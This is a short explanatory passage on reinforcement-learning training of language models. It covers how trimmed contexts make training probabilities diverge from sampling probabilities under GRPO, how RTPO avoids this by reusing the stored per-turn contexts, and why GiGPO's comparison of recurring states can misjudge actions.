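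Removing text from the context also causes an error if training doesn't remove the same text. The model samples each token after reading the shortened context, but some training code computes the token's probability from the full history. Early in GRPO training on mathematics, the average ratio of the training probability to the sampling probability was 0.89 per token. Over 100 tokens, this makes the response appear about 100,000 times less likely than it was when the model produced it. RTPO stores the exact context from each turn and reuses it in training, which kept the ratio at 1.0.

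Merged states can also be useful, because trajectories that pass through the same state can be compared without a saved environment. He and colleagues describe an earlier method, GiGPO, which finds states that recur across trajectories and compares what happened after each visit. Two different histories are never the same prefix, so a recurring state must leave out some of the history. The comparison is fair if the omitted part affects neither the later rewards nor the model's later choices. But in the example with two plans, the comparison would rate U and W as equally good, although each is right after one plan and wrong after the other.
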